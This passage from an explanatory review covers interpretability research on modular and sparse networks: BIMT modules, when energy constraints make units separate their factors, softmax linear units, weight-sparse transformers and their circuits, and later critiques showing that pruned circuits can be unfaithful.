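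Separation was less clear in a network with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module reduced vertical movements by 91%, but disabling the other reduced horizontal movements by only 42%. Some sharing is unavoidable in the key task because both modules need the input that identifies the correct key, and that input stayed connected to both at every penalty strength.

Success rates had also fallen by the time modules appeared, by an average of 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8% in the key task. As the penalty grew, the networks for the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. Studying a modular network trained this way may therefore not reveal how an agent trained without the penalty avoids obstacles.

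A sparse network can reveal something useful about an agent even when it forms only one module. Soligo and colleagues trained such a network to play the video game Pong, and its module had strong connections to the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could rely on the opponent's position as a clue, but this would fail against an opponent with a different strategy. When they removed that input and retrained the agent, its performance dropped only slightly.

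### When units separate their factors

BIMT arranges groups of connections, and its results do not explain when individual units will separate factors. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. Like Ridgeway and Mozer, they call a code modular when each unit depends on at most one factor, which is disentanglement as defined earlier.

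They analyse a linear code under two constraints inspired by biology. Activations cannot be negative, just as a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times, and the code must use as little energy as possible while allowing perfect linear recovery of the factors. The energy is

$$\big\langle \|z\|^2 \big\rangle + \lambda\left(\|W_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{out}}\|^2\right)$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector, the angle brackets denote an average over the data, and the two matrices contain the weights that encode and decode the factors. Ordinary networks often have similar constraints, because ReLU prevents negative activations and weight decay penalises large weights.

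Their simplest example compares one mixed unit with two separate ones. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be uncorrelated factors with mean 0:

$$\text{mixed: } s_1 + s_2 + b \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } s_1 + b' \ \text{ and } \ s_2 + b''$$

Each bias has to be just large enough to keep its unit from becoming negative. Because the factors are uncorrelated, their variances add the same amount to the energy in both cases. The mixed unit therefore uses less energy when

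$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$$

Suppose each factor ranges from −1 to 1. The separate units each need a bias of 1, so the right-hand side is 2. If both factors are sometimes −1 at the same time, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, so the left-hand side is 4 and separate units use less energy.

Now suppose the data contain only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The factors have the same ranges and are still uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1. The mixed unit needs a bias of only 1, so it uses less energy (1 against 2). A second mixed unit for $s_1 - s_2$ reduces energy by the same amount and makes both factors recoverable. Dividing both units by $\sqrt2$ gives the earlier rotated code with biases added. Its total activity cost is 2, compared with 3 for the separate code, and the weight costs are equal.

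Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition, for any dataset, for the best code to have separate units for each factor. The condition depends on the factors' extreme values and correlations, but not on $\lambda$. In particular, it holds whenever every pair of factors occurs in all four combinations of extreme values. For example, suppose that size and brightness are each either −1 or 1 and agree in 95% of images. Although their correlation is 0.9, the best code has separate units for them, because small bright objects and large dark ones sometimes occur.

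Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in a non-linear network that located a single bright pixel in an image. The image had nine regions with nine positions each, and the network had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden units represented them separately, but only if the network had the biological constraints. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the data made the units increasingly mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that kept all the extreme combinations caused less mixing than removing those combinations did. The researchers found the same pattern in an autoencoder trained on realistic images.

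The condition also suggests a difficulty when one factor implies another. The word "short" always begins with S, so one of the four combinations never occurs. If words beginning with S are a minority, the formula predicts a mixed code, because a unit for "begins with S but is not 'short'" uses less energy than one for all S words. Sparse autoencoders, which use a different penalty, produced a similar unit through absorption. Collecting more ordinary text would not supply the missing combination, though more data might supply a rare one, such as a small bright object.

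## Training language models with sparse activations and sparse weights

Two teams have trained language models to be sparse, rather than fitting a sparse code to a finished model as an SAE does. Researchers at Anthropic encouraged sparse activations in 2022, and a team at OpenAI enforced sparse weights in 2025.

Both teams trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, whose neurons process each token separately.

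### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each MLP neuron to respond to one concept. Standard activation functions transform each neuron's input separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which divides a total of 1 among the neurons and gives most of it to those with the largest inputs. For example, a layer of eight neurons might receive either of two equally strong concepts. One puts an input of 4 on a single neuron, and the other puts 2 on each of four neurons, so both input vectors have a length of 4. SoLU turns the 4 into 3.5 and each 2 into 0.44. The output vector has a length of 3.5 for the first concept but only 0.9 for the second, which creates pressure during training to give concepts their own neurons.

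In early tests, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, after SoLU. With this addition, models of 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size. The largest had about 50 billion parameters.

Members of the team then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They read passages that strongly activated the neuron and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. For models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons with such a rule was about 35% in the standard models and about 60% in the SoLU models. For the 64-layer models, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due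 to chance with 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model with the additional normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

### Superposition hidden by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale. In the eight-neuron example, both output vectors have a length of 2.8 after normalisation. The next layer can therefore use the spread-out concept just as easily as the one with its own neuron. But the team inspected neurons before normalisation, where the spread-out concept is a quarter as strong and so easy to overlook.

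Elhage and colleagues looked for signs that their models used this loophole. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. A team member sorted about a thousand of its activations by whether the text matched this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result is consistent with the recovery in performance, which one would expect if the models needed superposition and normalisation made it possible again.

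Elhage and colleagues wrote that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may make others harder to find. They later warned that designing models to make a neuron's strong activations readable had made those activations a worse guide to its weaker ones.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, whose individual coordinates are called channels. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, spreading a concept over many of them becomes difficult. A forum post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives another reason for restricting connections: zero weights guarantee that features interact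 with few others, without the small unwanted connections that superposition creates.

The models resemble GPT-2 but learned only from Python code, which larger language models had written. Training repeats two steps:

1. An ordinary optimiser updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the algorithm keeps a fixed fraction of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero.

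For example, if the second step keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, 0.02, −0.6 and 0.1, it leaves 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6. Unlike an L1 penalty, this step does not shrink the weights it keeps. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense and becomes sparser over the first half of training.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Gao and colleagues also limited the number of non-zero activations, usually keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. They left one table dense, which adjusts the prediction of the next token according to the current one. Without it, the model would have had to use some of its few non-zero weights to memorise common pairs of tokens.

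### Pruning a model to a single task

To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one task, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it continues with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The parts it can remove, called nodes, are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. The algorithm learns an on-or-off switch for every node by minimising the task's loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. It fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation).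 The target loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same performance on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse model may have only a few, so the dense circuit would look larger even with the same number of nodes. A later replication, described below, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models in most comparisons.

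### Closing a quotation

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, a part of an attention layer that decides how much information to take from each earlier token. The head computes a query $q$ for the current token, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ for each token $s$. In simplified form, with one channel for each, its output is

$$\sum_s a_s v_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{q k_s}}{\sum_r e^{q k_r}}$$

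The weight $a_s$ is largest for tokens whose keys best match the query. The circuit works as follows:

1. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks. Its output is positive for both kinds.
2. Another neuron in that layer records the kind of mark, with a positive output for double and a negative one for single.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the kind as its value. The query is always positive, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its kind to the current token.
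4. A positive result makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative result a single one.

Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the 19 other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets 89% of the attention, and the output is +0.89 for a double mark or −0.89 for a single one.

To check the claim about the query, the researchers held the query constant across all the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant query is therefore a good approximation, although the real query seems to vary a little in a useful way.

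The circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the head's query-key channel and its value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. On the full training data, they found that one node's activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But they picked this node as a good example, and some other nodes have more than one meaning outside the task.

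### Counting brackets

A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. It has to keep track of nesting depth:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates three channels, which an attention head combines into a single value.
2. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all $n$ tokens so far. Its output is the average of their values, which is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by $n$.
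3. Another head uses this average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head attends to the earlier tokens and predicts two closing brackets. Otherwise its attention goes to a "sink", a learned constant that absorbs attention when nothing matches, and the model predicts one.

If this account is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because averaging over more tokens weakens the signal. For example, one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates a flat list from a nested one. With two brackets in 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should treat the nested list as flat.

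The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists in this way. The circuit also suggested that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would cause the opposite error, making the model treat a flat list as nested. Adding such a bracket did cause this error. Lengthening the list also caused dense models of similar ability to fail, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

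These predictions are the study's strongest evidence that a sparse circuit helped people understand a model. They are about how the whole model behaves on new inputs, so they test more than whether the pruned circuit can do the original task.

Finding the circuit still took a lot of manual work. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out other components with 1,217 more edges, and rescaled some of the remaining nodes to compensate for parts that seemed redundant. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

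The only other circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand copies a variable's name to the place where the program defines its type, and later uses the name to look up the type. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's time. For the other 17 tasks, the main evidence is circuit size.

### Mixed nodes and the cost of training

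Sparse weights reduced superposition without removing it. In circuits for more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues often found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. They suggest that wider models might separate these concepts, since their models have thousands of units per layer while some SAEs have millions. But they consider it possible that a little superposition is always useful to a network.

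Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of ordinary code. Making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, so size can offset some of the loss in accuracy. Longer training also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The team had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

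The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights prevent this. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help somewhat, but do not think these models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

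### Bridges to dense models

Because large sparse models are impractical, Gao and colleagues also tried using a small one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two to correspond at each layer through a "bridge", which consists of an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. The training loss penalizes errors in both conversions. It also penalizes differences from the dense model's final prediction when a text passes through the early layers of one model, crosses a bridge, and continues through the later layers of the other.

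A bridge lets researchers change one readable channel in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the dense model. When they changed the channel for the kind of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also changed a channel that indicates whether a line starts with a word such as "while" and should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

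These are two hand-picked examples, and the team calls the results preliminary. The tests measured only the intended change. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, steering units that looked specific to one concept often affected other concepts too, so a bridge would also need to be tested for such side effects.

### Circuits that misrepresent the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. One model was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights non-zero. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task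 loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but four tests suggested that they did not show how the original model worked:

- **A nonsense task:** Drori asked for a circuit that continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about Leo with "is". Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.
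- **Missing attention:** to choose a pronoun, a head in the original model attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token and relied on value channels that hardly responded to anything except names.
- **Changed roles:** one node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit. In the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate which kind of sentence it was.
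- **Different behaviour on new inputs:** in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found this shortcut, and their circuits failed when both names had the same gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on those sentences.

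Pruning can produce such circuits because it determines what to remove as well as what to keep. One commenter on the post points out that two nodes may normally cancel each other, so removing only one creates an effect that the intact model does not have. The commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, since a faithful circuit should work whatever the choice.

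Layer normalisation provides another loophole, as it did for SoLU. In the original model, many nodes may each contribute a little to the correct answer. A pruned circuit keeps only a few, so their combined output is weak, but the final normalisation scales it up. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved behaviour on same-gender names in one sparse model but worsened it in another.

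These results do not apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than using their averages, which would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Drori also stresses that the tests show a fault in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

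Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is a weak test. They found it much harder to pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs. Their bracket circuit has better support than Drori's circuits because it led to a correct prediction of how the unpruned model would fail, whereas Drori's shortcut circuits led to the wrong prediction about the unpruned model.

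### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without pruning for a task. They asked whether a short description can predict when a weight matters anywhere in ordinary text. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four models: one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and the dense model Pythia-70M.

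For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as one that returns "true" when the current token is a number. To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{described}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

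Here $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{described}}$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the description applies. The inverse score uses the same formula but keeps the weight only where the description does not apply. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only on numbers leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, recovery is 0.8. If keeping it everywhere except on numbers leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, the inverse score is 0.2. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25 and the description applies to at most half of all positions.

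In the paper's worked examples, the two scores nearly always add up to about 1, as they do here. This is expected when the effects at different positions simply add together, and it leaves the inverse score with little information to add. The limit on how often a description may apply is therefore important, because a description that applied everywhere would get perfect scores.

The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The strictest test uses ten new samples of text and requires the average score to be high and clearly distinguishable from noise.

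| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns and is higher than the strictest test's results. A conference abstract that evidently describes the same study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Those figures match the results for one new sample. The strictest test gives lower percentages but a larger relative gap between sparse and dense models. On that test, Drori's sparse model has about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one.

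Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions also changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The sparse models did best on weights with a large effect on the loss, and about a quarter of those weights passed the strictest test.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because about 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero and only the other 1% affect its output. Of these nonzero weights, 85% failed the strictest test.

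Some of these failures may occur because the descriptions are too limited. One weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when limited to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also mention the eight tokens before it. Other weights may depend on meaning or on text further back, which these short functions cannot easily express.

A neuron's weights can also show details that its label leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers, but some of its nine input weights respond separately to numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also has weights that suppress it on verbs of thought and on "would" and "could".

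However, a description of when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does. Most of the descriptions concern a single token, and Heap and colleagues found SAE units that responded to single tokens even in random networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test an untrained sparse model, so some of the difference they found between sparse and dense models could come from each neuron having so few connections rather than from what the sparse models learned.

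### Circuit size and understanding

Circuit size is a poor measure of how understandable a circuit is, partly because minimising size alone could produce nodes that are harder to explain. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, "on" and "off", without harming performance. If it can, an explanation does not need to account for different strengths of activation. At a fixed model size, allowing more non-zero weights generally made this reduction easier but made the circuits larger.

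Sparse training may also be unnecessary for finding compact circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. If this result holds widely, the main advantage of sparse weights would be that they make connections easier to read, since small circuits would exist without them.

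Optimising for sparse weights produced some understanding. The bracket circuit let researchers predict errors they had not yet observed, which meets the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding a network's decisions. For most of the other tasks, the published evidence shows only that a smaller set of nodes and edges can give the right answers, which was also true of Drori's nonsense circuit, even though the model had never learned the rule.
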